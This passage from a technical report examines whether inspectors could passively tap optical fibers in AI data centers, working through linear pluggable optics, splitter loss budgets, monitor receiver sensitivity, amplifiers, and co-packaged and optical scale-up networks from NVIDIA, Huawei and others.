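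### The LPO specification

These limits do not carry over directly to linear links, which have their own specification. The LPO MSA (Linear Pluggable Optics Multi-Source Agreement) is an industry group whose members include Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA. Lightwave's *LPO MSA releases Linear Pluggable Optical Modules specification* (2025) reports that the group completed its first specification, 100G-DR-LPO, in March 2025. The specification covers single-mode links with 100 Gb/s lanes, for connections of up to 800 Gb/s. It sets optical and electrical requirements for switches, network cards and modules, whereas an ordinary optical standard can leave out the switch because the retimer isolates it from the fiber.

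A second specification, 400G-FR4-LPO, followed in September 2025. It puts four wavelengths on one pair of fibers and, according to Converge Digest's *ECOC25* (2025), supports at least 500 meters. Conventional FR4 modules are rated for 2 kilometers, so one drawback of removing the retimer is shorter reach, although most links inside a building are under 500 meters.

Calvin and Louchet note that the LPO MSA and the IEEE, the engineering body that standardizes Ethernet, use different reference receivers and different limits for a module's light. An inspector's receiver that meets the IEEE's requirements may therefore be unable to read every linear link that meets the LPO MSA's. Lightwave's *Linear Pluggable Optics consortium to define linear pluggable optics (LPO) specifications* says the LPO MSA's initial target was a link with linear modules at both ends. Nowell and Roberts treat the linear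 version of an 800 Gb/s interface as a separate type, and promise a working link only when both ends use the same type. Calvin and Louchet say only that linear modules could "potentially" work with retimed ones.

The safest monitor receiver would therefore imitate the intended one, with a linear module feeding a chip as capable as the far switch's. The inspector could test it with the group's procedure, in which an instrument generates a deliberately poor optical signal and engineers count the errors at the far end. Even a good imitation would be at a disadvantage, because the coming Ethernet standard for 200 Gb/s lanes includes optional link training, in which the receiver can request changes to the transmitter's settings. A receiver on a monitor leg can't send these requests, so it would get a signal adjusted for the intended receiver.

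The inspected party also has some influence over how readable the copy is. On a linear link, the shape of the optical signal depends partly on H₁, a setting in the operator's switch. An operator could choose a setting that its own receiver, which gets most of the light, handles easily but that causes too many errors on the weaker monitor leg. The inspector could guard against this by measuring TDECQ at the splitter and holding the operator to an agreed limit.

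### Error rates on a real switch

The most detailed published tests come from Luo and colleagues at ByteDance, Keysight and the network equipment maker Ruijie. They used a 51.2 Tb/s switch with 64 ports of 800 Gb/s and kept the signal loss on the circuit board below 7 dB for every port. They moved linear modules from two vendors through all 64 ports and measured how often the receiving chip misread a bit before error correction. Ethernet allows about 2 errors in 10,000 bits at this stage.

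Over a few meters of single-mode fiber, the error rate was between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 trillion, at least 20,000 times below the allowed maximum. Extending the fiber to 500 meters made no significant difference. Error correction can repair up to 15 bad symbols in each block of 544, where a symbol is ten bits. On the typical ports examined over 500 meters, no block had more than one bad symbol.

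Multimode links did worse, with error rates from about 1 in 100 million to 1 in 200,000 over 50 meters and two to five bad symbols in the worst blocks. Retuning the switch and the modules hardly helped, and Luo and colleagues blame the nonlinear behavior of the multimode optics. They recommend putting single-mode modules into production first.

Tuning mattered more on the single-mode links. With one fixed module setting, some of the ports closest to the switch chip had more errors than ports farther away, even though their signal had lost less power. Changing the module's amplifier settings cut the errors on these ports by a factor of about 100. The team therefore proposes storing several settings in each module and having the switch select one for each port. The team also found that the link's error rate did not closely follow the standard measure of the electrical signal entering the module,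 so a good measurement there doesn't guarantee a low error rate.

These results show that linear links at 100 Gb/s per lane can have a lot of margin, which could help an inspector. However, the team had designed the switch for linear modules and optimized the settings, and it tested the link with the intended receiver, not with a third party's receiver reading a fraction of the light.

### The argument over power and compatibility

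Power is the main reason to accept this tuning. For a large cluster of NVIDIA GB300 chips with a three-layer network, Patel and colleagues calculate that using linear modules in the network between the AI servers would reduce total transceiver power by 36 percent and network power by 16 percent. The network uses only about 9 percent of the cluster's power in their model, so the whole cluster would use about 1.4 percent less. Luo and colleagues report that the parts for linear modules cost about 30 percent less and that the modules reduce delay by 60 to 90 nanoseconds in each direction.

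Co-packaged optics saves more power than linear pluggable optics, but the difference is smaller than it looks from transceiver power alone. In the same model, co-packaged optics cuts transceiver power by 84 percent but network power by only 23 percent, because the optical engines and lasers move into the switches. Andy Bechtolsheim, a co-founder of the switch maker Arista, has argued that the two designs are about equally efficient in the 1.6 Tb/s generation. APNIC reports that he sees no reason to accept a switch whose optics are hard to replace when linear modules offer similar savings.

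The main objection to linear modules is compatibility. Without retimers, the link depends on the quality of every board, connector, amplifier and laser along the path, so a customer can no longer assume that one company's module will work in another's switch. LPO's supporters point to joint tests in 2024, in which LPO MSA members connected equipment from several companies at 400 and 800 Gb/s. According to Lightwave, the links had more margin than the draft specification required. But the companies were testing their own products, and Ethernet Alliance's *ECOC 2025* (2025) still singles out mixtures of retimed and linear optics from different vendors for especially thorough testing.

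### Lanes of 200 Gb/s

At 200 Gb/s per lane, the case against LPO is much stronger. In *Linear Pluggable Optics Beyond 112G* (2024), Google engineers Zhou and Liu modeled a link with 25 dB of electrical loss between each switch chip and its module. They found that a fully linear link needs a signal-to-noise ratio 11.5 dB higher in its optical part than a retimed link. A photodetector's current is proportional to the optical power, and electrical power to the square of the current, so the receiver would need about 5.7 dB more light, or almost four times as much. Zhou and Liu conclude that fully linear modules are not viable at this speed.

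This is a model with an idealized receiver, not a measurement, but it agrees well with a separate simulation by engineers at Meta. When both assume some extra boosting in the module and no noise from the electrical path, the calculated loss is 4 to 4.5 dB of optical power.

Zhou and Liu also modeled links with only one retimer. With the retimer before the fiber, the signal-to-noise penalty drops from 11.5 dB to less than 1 dB. With the retimer after the fiber, it only drops to 10.7 dB. The placement matters because the circuit board at the sending end weakens the signal's high frequencies before the optical link adds noise. When the receiver boosts those frequencies to compensate, it also boosts the noise. Loss after the fiber weakens the signal and this noise together, so it does far less harm.

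The second of these links closely resembles the inspector's, where the light comes from a linear module and the receiver has its own retimer right behind the photodetector. In Zhou and Liu's model, the inspector's receiver would need about 5.3 dB more light than on a retimed link, or more than three times as much, not counting the splitter's loss. Better electronics at the receiver could make up little of this difference.

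Supporters of LPO reply that the electrical loss can be lower. Bechtolsheim suggests connecting the switch chip to the front panel with internal cables, which lose less power than circuit boards. Semtech, which makes chips for linear modules, says in *AI data center basics what is linear pluggable optics LPO* that the emerging electrical standard for this speed targets 22 dB of loss between chips. Companies including MACOM and Eoptolink demonstrated linear modules at 200 Gb/s per lane in 2024, so such links are possible under favorable conditions. Zhou and Liu object that typical switches do not provide those conditions.

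The industry seems to be leaning toward half-retimed modules for the first products at this speed. Nowell and Roberts expect operators to deploy them before fully linear ones. Ramachandra and Rezaie agree, citing the research firm Cignal AI, which reported that every company it met demonstrating a linear 1.6 Tb/s module at a 2025 trade show also had a half-retimed one. Half-retimed modules would still save substantial power. Nowell and Roberts estimate that they use 17 to 22 watts, compared with 25 to 30 watts for fully retimed ones. If operators choose half-retimed modules, the fastest pluggable links will still send a clean optical signal, which an inspector could read with much the same receiver as on an ordinary link.

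## Whether a splitter still fits in the link's loss budget

Even if an inspector can reach a fiber, the link's loss budget may be too small to add a splitter. *Designing for fiber TAPs*, a 2018 guide from the cabling maker CommScope, notes that Ethernet standards make no special provision for the loss from taps. The budgets it lists fall from 12.5 dB for 10-megabit Ethernet in 1982 to 1.5 dB for a 100-gigabit link in 2010. The lowest budgets are for short multimode links. A single-mode link of up to 500 meters in an AI data center has a budget of about 3 dB.

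Both legs of the splitter need enough light, and whatever one leg gains the other loses.

### The live leg of a 500-meter link

The loss that a splitter adds to the live leg, in decibels, is

live-leg loss = −10 × log₁₀(share kept) + excess loss + splice loss

Excess loss is light that the splitter scatters or absorbs, and Cankaya puts it below 0.2 dB for a good splitter. Installing a splitter also requires two splices, joints where a technician melts two fiber ends together, and each adds 0.05 dB of loss. A 90/10 splitter keeps 90 percent of the light on the live leg, which is a loss of 0.46 dB. Allowing 0.2 dB for excess loss and 0.1 dB for the splices brings the total to 0.76 dB. The same calculation gives 10.3 dB for the monitor leg, which receives 10 percent of the light.

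The fiber and connectors use up part of the 3 dB loss budget before a splitter is added. At 0.4 dB per kilometer, 500 meters of single-mode fiber loses 0.2 dB. Each mating, a place where two connectors meet, loses about 0.35 dB. A direct cable between two machines has two matings, and a route through two patch panels, as in NVIDIA's reference design, has four. The link therefore loses 0.9 dB or 1.6 dB, which leaves 2.1 dB or 1.4 dB of the budget. The table subtracts the splitter's loss from those remainders, with all values in decibels.

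| Split (live/monitor) | Live-leg loss | Monitor-leg loss | Margin left, two matings | Margin left, four matings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 3.31 | 3.31 | −1.21 | −1.91 |
| 70/30 | 1.85 | 5.53 | 0.25 | −0.45 |
| 80/20 | 1.27 | 7.29 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| 90/10 | 0.76 | 10.30 | 1.34 | 0.64 |
| 95/5 | 0.52 | 13.31 | 1.58 | 0.88 |

The loss from a 50/50 splitter alone exceeds the budget. Cankaya concludes that 90/10 and 95/5 splitters are feasible on the single-mode links between groups of AI chips, with either kind of cabling. He counts a margin of at least 1.5 dB as feasible and one of 0.5 to 1.5 dB as marginal. By that scale, only the 95/5 splitter with two connector matings is feasible at the full 500 meters, and the other three combinations are marginal. Shorter links hardly help, because the fiber accounts for only 0.2 dB and most of the loss is in the connectors.

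The figures also apply only if the technician cuts the operator's fiber and splices the splitter in. Plugging it in at an existing connection is easier, but it turns one mating into two. A plugged-in 90/10 splitter adds about 1.0 dB of loss and leaves the four-mating link with 0.4 dB of margin, which Cankaya would count as infeasible.

### The live leg at 200 Gb/s per lane

Doubling the lane speed barely changes this calculation. *Extinction ratio in DR links* (Dawe, 2026) gives the draft figures, as of summer 2026, for IEEE 802.3dj, the coming Ethernet standard for 200 Gb/s lanes. A 500-meter link has a total power budget of 6.7 dB, of which 3.7 dB compensates for signal imperfections. The other 3 dB is for cabling loss, the same as in the example above. The allowance for cabling loss is 3.5 dB in a version with four wavelengths on one fiber and 4 dB in a longer-reach version.

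Most of the 3.7 dB is for distortion, measured as TDECQ. *802.3dj D3.0 Comment Resolution Optical Topics*, a set of slides by the standard's editors (Issenhuth, Brown and colleagues, 2026), discusses a proposal to allow more distortion, which would raise the total budget to 7.2 dB. The loss allowed for cabling would stay at 3 dB, so the change would leave no more room for a splitter.

The standard assumes slightly worse cabling parts than Cankaya does. *Fiber channel model* (Stone, 2026), by a Meta engineer, describes the IEEE's reference link as two connectors at 0.5 dB each plus 500 meters of fiber at 0.5 dB per kilometer, for a total loss of 1.25 dB. A 90/10 splitter would leave 1.0 dB of margin, and a 95/5 splitter would leave 1.2 dB. Meta's own example has four connectors at 0.35 dB each and about 400 meters of fiber. It loses 1.6 dB, the same as the four-mating link above, so a 90/10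 splitter would leave about 0.6 dB.

The loss allowance for cabling has been stable for some time. *DR family interoperability, signal detect and average power limits* (Dawe, 2023) gives it as 3 dB for 50 Gb/s lanes and between 2.6 and 3 dB for 100 Gb/s lanes. Faster receivers need more light, so the standards require stronger transmitters rather than reducing the allowance. The minimum transmitted signal strength, measured as optical modulation amplitude (OMA), is −3 dBm at 50 Gb/s and −0.8 dBm at 100 Gb/s. The current draft requires −0.1 dBm for a clean signal at 200 Gb/s.

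Reflections between connectors can reduce the 3 dB limit, because the draft bases the permitted loss on the number and strength of the reflections. With five connectors that each reflect less than about 1/30,000 of the light, the limit stays at 3 dB. With four connectors that each reflect up to 1/3,000, it drops to 2.7 dB. With five of these it is 2.5 dB, and the draft doesn't permit six.

Splicing a 90/10 splitter into a link like Meta's with four of these poorer connectors would bring its loss to 2.4 dB, which is still within the limit. Plugging the splitter in with connectors instead would bring the loss to 2.6 dB and add a fifth connection. If that connection were no better than the other four, the link would exceed its new limit of 2.5 dB.

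A link whose loss exceeds the standard's limit may still work, because many parts perform better than the standard requires. Fan and Bernier (2026), in *Consideration on Tx/Rx OMAouter for DR4, FR4-500 and FR4*, tested 32 modules with eight channels each at three temperatures. Even the worst channel needed about 2.1 dB less light than the draft allows, at an error rate roughly ten times stricter than the usual limit. That margin would cover a 70/30 splitter, but these were laboratory tests of modules that had not spent years in service.

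Module makers would like to use the reserve themselves. Fan and Bernier of Huawei propose lowering both the minimum transmit power and the receiver's limit by 0.5 dB to save power and cost. Dawe of NVIDIA proposes tightening the receiver's limit by 0.2 dB to make transmitters easier to build. Both proposals leave the 3 dB for cabling intact but would shrink the unofficial reserve that an inspector might otherwise count on. Huawei's would also let transmitters send less light into the splitter.

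### Received power in Meta's data centers

The best evidence on how much reserve working links have comes from Meta. *Production Monitoring of Optics in Meta Datacenters* describes how the company monitors its optical modules from introduction to end of service. John, He and colleagues explain that a single failed link matters more in AI clusters because many chips depend on each other to run the same training job.

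Cankaya takes a plot from their paper that shows the lowest optical power received over a day for one representative type of module. He gives a value of −3.42 dBm for "P1", presumably the first percentile, and a tail that extends below −8 dBm. If P1 is the first percentile, fewer than one percent of the measurements are in the tail, but some of those are more than 4 dB below P1, and a splitter would reduce the received power further.

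From this, Cankaya infers that even 0.5 dB of tap loss would measurably increase failures across a fleet, especially as lasers age. This is a reasonable inference rather than a measurement. The plot shows the spread of received power, but estimating a failure rate would also require knowing how many links are within 0.5 dB of failing. His 0.5 dB is also slightly low because it includes only the light that a 90/10 splitter diverts. With excess and splice loss, the total loss is the 0.76 dB in the table.

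A loss that looks negligible on one link would matter in a large cluster if even a very small fraction of links were weak. Suppose, for illustration, that one fiber in 10,000 is within 0.76 dB of failing. A cluster with 100,000 endpoints has about 800,000 fibers between its servers and switches, so adding splitters to all of them would cause about 80 to fail. Optical modules report received power, so the operator could find many of these fibers and clean the connectors or replace the modules before the inspector arrives. Links that weaken later would be harder to deal with.

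Cankaya prefers 95/5 splitters where possible. Compared with a 90/10 splitter, a 95/5 splitter reduces the live leg's loss by only 0.24 dB and halves the light sent to the monitor leg.

### Reading the monitor leg

A receiver's sensitivity is the weakest signal it can read with few enough errors for error correction to repair. It depends strongly on the symbol rate, measured in gigabaud (GBaud), or billions of symbols per second. At two bits per symbol, a 112 GBaud lane carries 224 Gb/s, of which about 200 Gb/s is data, and a 56 GBaud lane carries half that. Cankaya's tables mistakenly label these rates "800G per lane" and "400G per lane", which are the speeds of ports with four lanes.

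Cankaya cites a 56 GBaud receiver by Chen and colleagues that needs an OMA of −9.7 dBm. The best 112 GBaud receiver he found, by Declercq and colleagues, needs −4.8 dBm, or about three times as much light. Both are direct receivers, in which the light goes straight to an ordinary photodiode without amplification.

The difference between the transmitted power and the receiver sensitivity determines the share of light that the monitor leg needs. At 112 GBaud with a +3 dBm transmitter, the difference is 7.8 dB, so it needs 10^(−0.78), or 17 percent, of the light. With a 0 dBm transmitter, it needs 33 percent. Excess and splice loss raise these shares to about 18 and 36 percent. At 56 GBaud, 5 to 11 percent would be enough before those losses.

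A newer receiver does slightly better. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A 3D-integrated BiCMOS-silicon photonics high-speed receiver realized using micro-transfer printing*, placed a tiny amplifier chip directly on a photonic chip to shorten the connection between them. At 112 GBaud, the receiver needed −5.2 dBm, which lowers the required share to 15 percent for the strong transmitter and 30 percent for the weak one. The team read the output with laboratory probes and counted the errors in software from recorded waveforms, so an inspector could not yet buy this receiver.

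This table gives the margin in decibels on the monitor leg for the two receivers Cankaya cites, allowing for 0.3 dB of excess and splice loss. A negative number means the receiver gets too little light.

| Split | 100 Gb/s lane, 0 dBm | 100 Gb/s lane, +3 dBm | 200 Gb/s lane, 0 dBm | 200 Gb/s lane, +3 dBm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 6.4 | 9.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 70/30 | 4.2 | 7.2 | −0.7 | 2.3 |
| 80/20 | 2.4 | 5.4 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
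| 90/10 | −0.6 | 2.4 | −5.5 | −2.5 |
| 95/5 | −3.6 | −0.6 | −8.5 | −5.5 |

Cankaya calls amplification "probably indispensable" at 112 GBaud. The table supports this for the 90/10 and 95/5 splitters he recommends, which leave the monitor's signal too weak without an amplifier, even with the strong transmitter. But an 80/20 splitter with a strong transmitter gives the monitor a readable signal without an amplifier, and on the four-mating link it leaves the live leg 0.1 dB inside the 3 dB limit.

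That limit is stricter than a strong transmitter needs, because it has to work for the weakest transmitter the standard permits. Adding up the light that both receivers need gives a better idea of what is physically possible. With a clean 200 Gb/s signal, the intended receiver needs −3.4 dBm under the draft. If the splitter is right next to the transmitter and followed by Meta's 1.6 dB of cabling, the live leg has to take 0.76 milliwatts from the transmitter to deliver that power after the cabling loss, the splitter's excess loss and a small allowance for other penalties. The monitor leg has to take 0.35 milliwatts to deliver −4.8 dBm. Together they need about 1.1 milliwatts, or +0.5 dBm.

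The weakest permitted transmitter supplies a little under 1 milliwatt, which is not quite enough for a tap without amplification. A clean transmitter at +3 dBm supplies 2 milliwatts. With a 70/30 splitter, this would leave more than 2 dB of reserve on each leg, although the link would exceed the standard's limit for cabling loss. At this speed, a tap therefore needs amplification if it has to work on every link that meets the standard, but some individual links can do without it.

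The unamplified case has less margin than this suggests, for two reasons. First, a distorted signal needs more light. At the maximum distortion, the draft requires a transmitter of at least +2.4 dBm, so +3 dBm would be close to the minimum, and an un-retimed signal could need several decibels more. Second, the operator controls the transmitter and could turn a strong one down to a level at which the live link still worked but the monitor did not. The inspector would notice the drop in power but would need an agreement that forbids it.

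The splitter's position affects the monitor leg but not the live leg, where the losses add up to the same total wherever the splitter is. The monitor leg gets the most light if the splitter is right after the transmitter, before the cabling has weakened the signal. But the two directions of a link have their transmitters at opposite ends, so the inspector needs splitters at both ends or has to accept a weaker copy of one direction. On a link like Meta's, that copy could be more than a decibel weaker.

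### Avalanche photodiodes and amplifiers

An inspector can make up for a weak copy with a better detector or an optical amplifier. Either one belongs on the monitor leg, where it takes no light from the live link.

In an avalanche photodiode, a strong electric field accelerates the electrons freed by light, and they knock loose more electrons. This multiplies the current before it reaches the electronic amplifier, so the amplifier's noise matters less. The multiplication adds noise of its own, which limits the benefit. Cankaya expects an improvement of 5 to 8 dB. *Spectrally and Power Efficient Optical Communication Systems* (2018) analyzes links with 100 Gb/s per wavelength. It calculates improvements of up to 4 to 6.2 dB over an ideal ordinary photodiode, depending on the material and design.

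At 100 Gb/s per lane, avalanche photodiodes would solve most of the problem. Cankaya cites a commercial long-reach module that uses them and needs only −12.1 dBm per lane. A 90/10 splitter delivers −10.3 dBm from a transmitter at 0 dBm, which would leave such a receiver almost 2 dB of margin.

The benefit of avalanche photodiodes is much less certain at 200 Gb/s per lane. Multiplying the current takes time, so a photodiode with more gain responds more slowly. Engineers express this limit as a gain-bandwidth product. If the product is 100 gigahertz, a photodiode that has to respond at 50 gigahertz can multiply the current by only about two. Gu and colleagues' receiver has a bandwidth of 51 gigahertz, whereas the 2018 analysis assumed photodiodes with 20 gigahertz at low gain, so its 4 to 6.2 dB benefit cannot be assumed for the faster lanes.

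A semiconductor optical amplifier, a small chip that strengthens light without converting it to an electrical signal, avoids the photodiode's speed limit. The 2018 analysis puts the benefit at about 6 dB at 100 Gb/s per wavelength. If the same held at 200 Gb/s, the amplifier would just cover the monitor leg's 5.5 dB shortfall with a 90/10 splitter and a 0 dBm transmitter. It would also be enough for a 95/5 splitter with a +3 dBm transmitter, but not for the 8.5 dB shortfall when that splitter is used with a 0 dBm transmitter.

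An optical amplifier adds random light to the signal and amplifies the noise already present. Cankaya lists as an open question whether the signal would stay clean enough, so the 6 dB is a plausible target but has not been demonstrated for these taps. He also mentions bismuth-doped fiber amplifiers, which are larger and more expensive. He estimates that amplification would cost hundreds to thousands of dollars, depending on the technology, for each link the inspector reads at the same time. An inspector who samples a few links at a time could share the amplifiers among many splitters.

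According to the 2018 analysis, adjusting the spacing of the four brightness levels and the receiver's thresholds for telling them apart can recover another 1 to 2 dB. An inspector can adjust only the thresholds, because the operator's transmitter sets the levels.

### Lane speed and packaging

Most of the difficulty on the monitor leg comes from lane speed. NVIDIA's pluggable Q3400 and co-packaged Q3450 both use 200 Gb/s lanes, so a monitor must read the same symbol rate from both. Broadcom's co-packaged Bailly uses 100 Gb/s lanes, which more sensitive receivers can read, although the inspector would lose some light in separating its four wavelengths. Comparing an older pluggable network with a new co-packaged one therefore makes co-packaging look worse for inspectors than it is.

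Part of the speed penalty may shrink as receivers improve. Doubling the symbol rate requires about twice the bandwidth. If the noise is equally strong at all frequencies, doubling the bandwidth raises the noise power by 3 dB, so the receiver needs 1.5 dB more light. The two receivers Cankaya cites differ by 4.9 dB in the light they need. Much of the remaining 3.4 dB is probably due to the difficulty of building a fast amplifier with little noise.

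Co-packaging could still affect the budget because it adds connectors inside the switch. In Converge Digest's *Lightmatter Targets CPO Manufacturing Bottleneck with Detachable vClick Optics*, the photonics company Lightmatter claims a loss of less than 1.5 dB for a connector that joins fiber to an optical engine. Two connectors at that limit, one at each end of a link, would lose 3 dB, as much as all the cabling. Not all of that loss would be new, because a pluggable module also loses some light between its photonic chip and the fiber.

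On links that follow the Ethernet standard, these losses don't reduce the cabling budget. Ethernet specifies the transmitted signal at the end of a two-meter cable plugged into the equipment. In a later explainer on co-packaged optics, CommScope argues that a co-packaged switch should be measured at the same point, with the cable plugged into its front panel. The manufacturer then has to use a stronger laser to make up for connector loss inside the switch, and the 3 dB outside remains available. A splitter at the front panel would get as much light as one on a conventional link.

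NVIDIA's Q3450 probably comes close to this, because it has to exchange light with conventional modules at the servers. A link between two Q3450s has no conventional module at either end, so its margin could be larger or smaller. An inspector could find out on site by measuring the light at the front panel.

Links designed only for co-packaged equipment may divide the loss budget differently. Semiconductor Engineering's *CPO Will Dominate Scale-Up* describes the path of light between an AI chip and a switch under an industry specification called the OCI MSA. It lists the laser, the optical engines and the connectors inside the boxes separately, and the customer has a separate budget for the path between the two front panels. That budget has to cover the connectors, fiber shuffles and optical switches along the way, as well as any splitter.

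Packaging could have a larger effect by changing the cabling around the switch. Stone's slides discuss future lanes of 400 Gb/s and describe an optical backplane that Meta is considering for racks with near-packaged or co-packaged optics. A technician would slide a machine into the rack and all its fibers would connect at once through connectors at the back, which would make a failed machine much faster to replace. The connectors would leave a gap between the fiber ends so that dust does less harm, but each would lose 0.5 to 0.7 dB instead of 0.35 dB.

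Stone calculates a total loss of 2.9 to 3.7 dB for a link with an optical backplane at both ends. Under today's 3 dB limit, that link would have at most 0.1 dB left, too little for any splitter in the table. If the same dust-resistant connectors were used only at the two ends of the link, without a backplane, the loss would be 1.9 to 2.3 dB. A 95/5 splitter would still fit, with as little as 0.2 dB to spare.

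Stone therefore asks for a higher loss limit of up to 4 dB. Even then, a 90/10 splitter would fit on a link with optical backplanes only if connector losses were near the low end of their range. On Meta's current cabling, a 4 dB limit would leave 2.4 dB, enough for a 70/30 splitter.

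## Where optics replaces copper and adds fiber

Co-packaged optics would add fiber to the scale-up network, where most systems have none. NVIDIA links the AI chips in a scale-up group with copper, which no passive tap can read, so each link converted to fiber could become a new capture point.

### The copper in a rack

NVIDIA connects the 72 AI chips in its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack through a copper spine, a set of prebuilt cable cartridges at the back. The Decoder's *GTC 2026* (2026) reports 5,000 cables totaling more than two miles. According to Patel and colleagues, a Rubin chip can send 14.4 Tb/s over its scale-up links and receive as much, and each cable carries about 200 Gb/s in each direction at once. One chip therefore needs 72 cables, and 72 chips need 5,184, which is consistent with the reported count.

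Sending signals in both directions over the same wires makes copper even harder to tap, because a tap would have to separate the two overlapping signals as well as compensate for the loss.

These scale-up links also have most of the bandwidth. In the previous generation, Blackwell, each chip had 7.2 Tb/s of scale-up bandwidth and 0.8 Tb/s of scale-out bandwidth in each direction. Taps on every scale-out fiber would therefore miss 90 percent of the bandwidth between chips.

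At 200 Gb/s per lane, copper reaches two meters at best, which limits a group to one or two racks. NVIDIA has enlarged its groups by packing more chips into each rack. Patel and colleagues point out that optics allows a group to spread over many racks instead, and they expect scale-up to become the main use of co-packaged optics.

### NVIDIA's plans for larger groups

NVIDIA presented several larger groups in March 2026. The table combines The Decoder's account with Counterpoint Research's *From Blackwell to Feynman* (2026), which estimates the group size for Feynman, the chip generation planned for 2028.

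| System | AI chips in one group | Links inside a rack | Links between racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVL72 | 72 | electrical | none |
| NVL144 (one Kyber rack) | 144 | electrical | none |
| NVL576 (eight racks of 72) | 576 | electrical | fiber |
| NVL1152 (eight Kyber racks) | 1,152 | electrical | fiber |
| Feynman generation | about 2,304 | fiber | fiber |

In the NVL576, optical engines in the scale-up switches would send data to neighboring racks. Counterpoint Research describes the cables between racks as passive fiber that plugs directly into the switch tray. This is much like the arrangement at the Q3450's front panel, and an inspector could put a splitter in the same place. In the Feynman generation, the optics would move onto the AI chip's own package, so even links within a rack would be optical.

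NVIDIA has built a prototype of the NVL576 from older chips, but the schedule is in dispute. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis, the research firm that publishes Patel and colleagues' work, reported that the Kyber rack had slipped by more than a year, to 2028. The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026) says the firm thinks the NVL576 will probably also be late or ship only in small volumes. According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA откладывает выпуск стоек Kyber на год и отказывается от архитектуры NVL72×2* (2026), the firm expects no scale-up switches with co-packaged optics before Feynman. TechNews' *SemiAnalysis 再爆 Kyber 延後，輝達否認* (2026) reports that NVIDIA denied the delay and said its roadmap had not changed.

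In 2022 NVIDIA announced Ranger, an optical scale-up system that would have joined 256 chips over fiber, but it later dropped the plan. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, write that the many optical modules and the second layer of switches made Ranger too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable to produce. Co-packaged optics reduces the power problem, but Ranger's cancellation is a reason to treat the newer announcements as plans.

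The co-packaged switches that customers are now installing leave the copper in place. *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches* (Rojas, 2026) describes a cluster in Quebec where the switches connect NVL72 racks to each other. The chips inside each rack still communicate over copper.

### A common specification and a vendor's forecast

Other companies are preparing for optical scale-up too. AMD, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI founded the Optical Compute Interconnect Multi-Source Agreement (OCI MSA) in March 2026. The group wants several vendors to be able to supply compatible parts, according to its founding announcement, *Optical Scale-up Consortium Established to Create an Open Specification for AI Infrastructure*.

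The group has since published version 1.0 of its specification for the optical signal. Converge Digest reports that one fiber carries four wavelengths in each direction, for a total of 212.5 Gb/s each way. At that rate, one fiber could replace one of the copper cables in the Rubin rack. A later generation would double the speed, and Tom's Hardware gives a long-term target of 3.2 Tb/s per fiber.

A common specification would help an inspector because a company could build one monitor receiver for equipment from several makers. But the inspector would still need to interpret the bits. Counterpoint Research expects NVIDIA to keep its proprietary NVLink protocol on top of the shared optical layer, and Cankaya notes that NVIDIA is moving toward encrypting NVLink traffic.

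The most specific dates for optical scale-up are the sales plans of one vendor, Lightmatter, which makes the detachable fiber connector. According to udn's *Lightmatter攜台廠OCP秀200Tbps交換器 CPO拚2029年大出貨* (2026), chief executive Nick Harris told Taiwanese reporters that he expects samples and small volumes of the company's co-packaged optics in 2027, a ramp-up from late 2028 and very large volumes in 2029.

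Harris also claimed that optical scale-up networks may need 10 to 100 times as much fiber as scale-out networks. Current bandwidths barely support the low end of that range. If every lane had its own fiber in each direction, a Blackwell chip would need 72 fibers for scale-up and eight for its scale-out link, a ratio of nine. But the scale-out network has two or three layers of switches, and each layer needs eight fibers per chip. Counting every layer, a scale-up group with one layer of switches would need only 3 to 4.5 times as much fiber as the scale-out network. A second scale-up layer at full bandwidth, which a group as large as the NVL576 might have, would raise the ratio to between 6 and 9.

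The ratio could grow with future chips. Chen (2026) reports in *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave* that NVIDIA's scale-up bandwidth per rack will rise about eightfold from Blackwell to Feynman. But some of that increase would come from putting more chips in each rack, and scale-out links are also getting faster. Lightmatter's design sends both directions over one fiber, which Harris says halves the amount needed. A ratio of 100 therefore looks unlikely, but even three times as much fiber as in the scale-out network would give an inspector much more to check.

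### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

Huawei already sells a system, the CloudMatrix 384, that joins 384 Ascend 910 AI chips into one group over a scale-up network running between racks. Patel and colleagues' 2025 article estimates that the system uses 6,912 linear pluggable modules of 400 Gb/s each, most of them for scale-up. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* repeats the module count but gives the speed as 800 Gb/s, while heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* gives it as 400 Gb/s.

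*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's wiring. Twelve racks hold 48 computing nodes, each with eight AI chips and seven switch chips on its circuit board. Each switch chip has 16 links to a second layer of switches in four separate racks, so 48 × 7 × 16 = 5,376 links connect the two layers. The second layer has 112 switch chips with 48 ports each, which gives the same total.

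The subtitle of Patel and colleagues' article gives 14 modules per AI chip, and 14 × 384 is also 5,376. Every link has two ends and would normally need two modules, but the numbers fit if each module serves two links. A 400 Gb/s module could do this by giving two of its four lanes to each link. The other 1,536 modules, four per chip, would then belong to the scale-out network. Huawei's description of the hardware counts switches and links, so it supports the scale of the estimate but not the exact number of modules.

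If the estimate is right, 2,688 optical cables connect the two layers. They would contain 5,376 fibers if each module combines its four lanes on one fiber per direction, or 21,504 if each lane has its own fiber in each direction. The cables all run from a computing rack to a switch rack, so an inspector could reach them without opening a machine. Because the modules are linear, the light would be harder to read than the light on a retimed link.

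Splitters on these fibers would still miss the data that the eight chips in a node can exchange through the switch chips on their own circuit board. No fiber carries that data, despite the article's subtitle, "100% Optics, 0% Copper".

### Two directions on one fiber

Links built to the OCI specification and Google's links between AI chips carry traffic in both directions over one fiber instead of two. Light beams traveling in opposite directions pass through each other without mixing, so each end only has to keep its outgoing light out of its own receiver.

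A splitter made by melting two fibers together can copy light traveling in both directions at once. It has two ends on each side, and light entering from one side leaves through both ends on the other. The maker normally closes off one of the four ends. If the maker leaves all four open, the link uses two of them, and the other two each deliver a copy of one direction. The live link loses no more light in either direction than it would with an ordinary splitter, and the inspector needs half as many devices.

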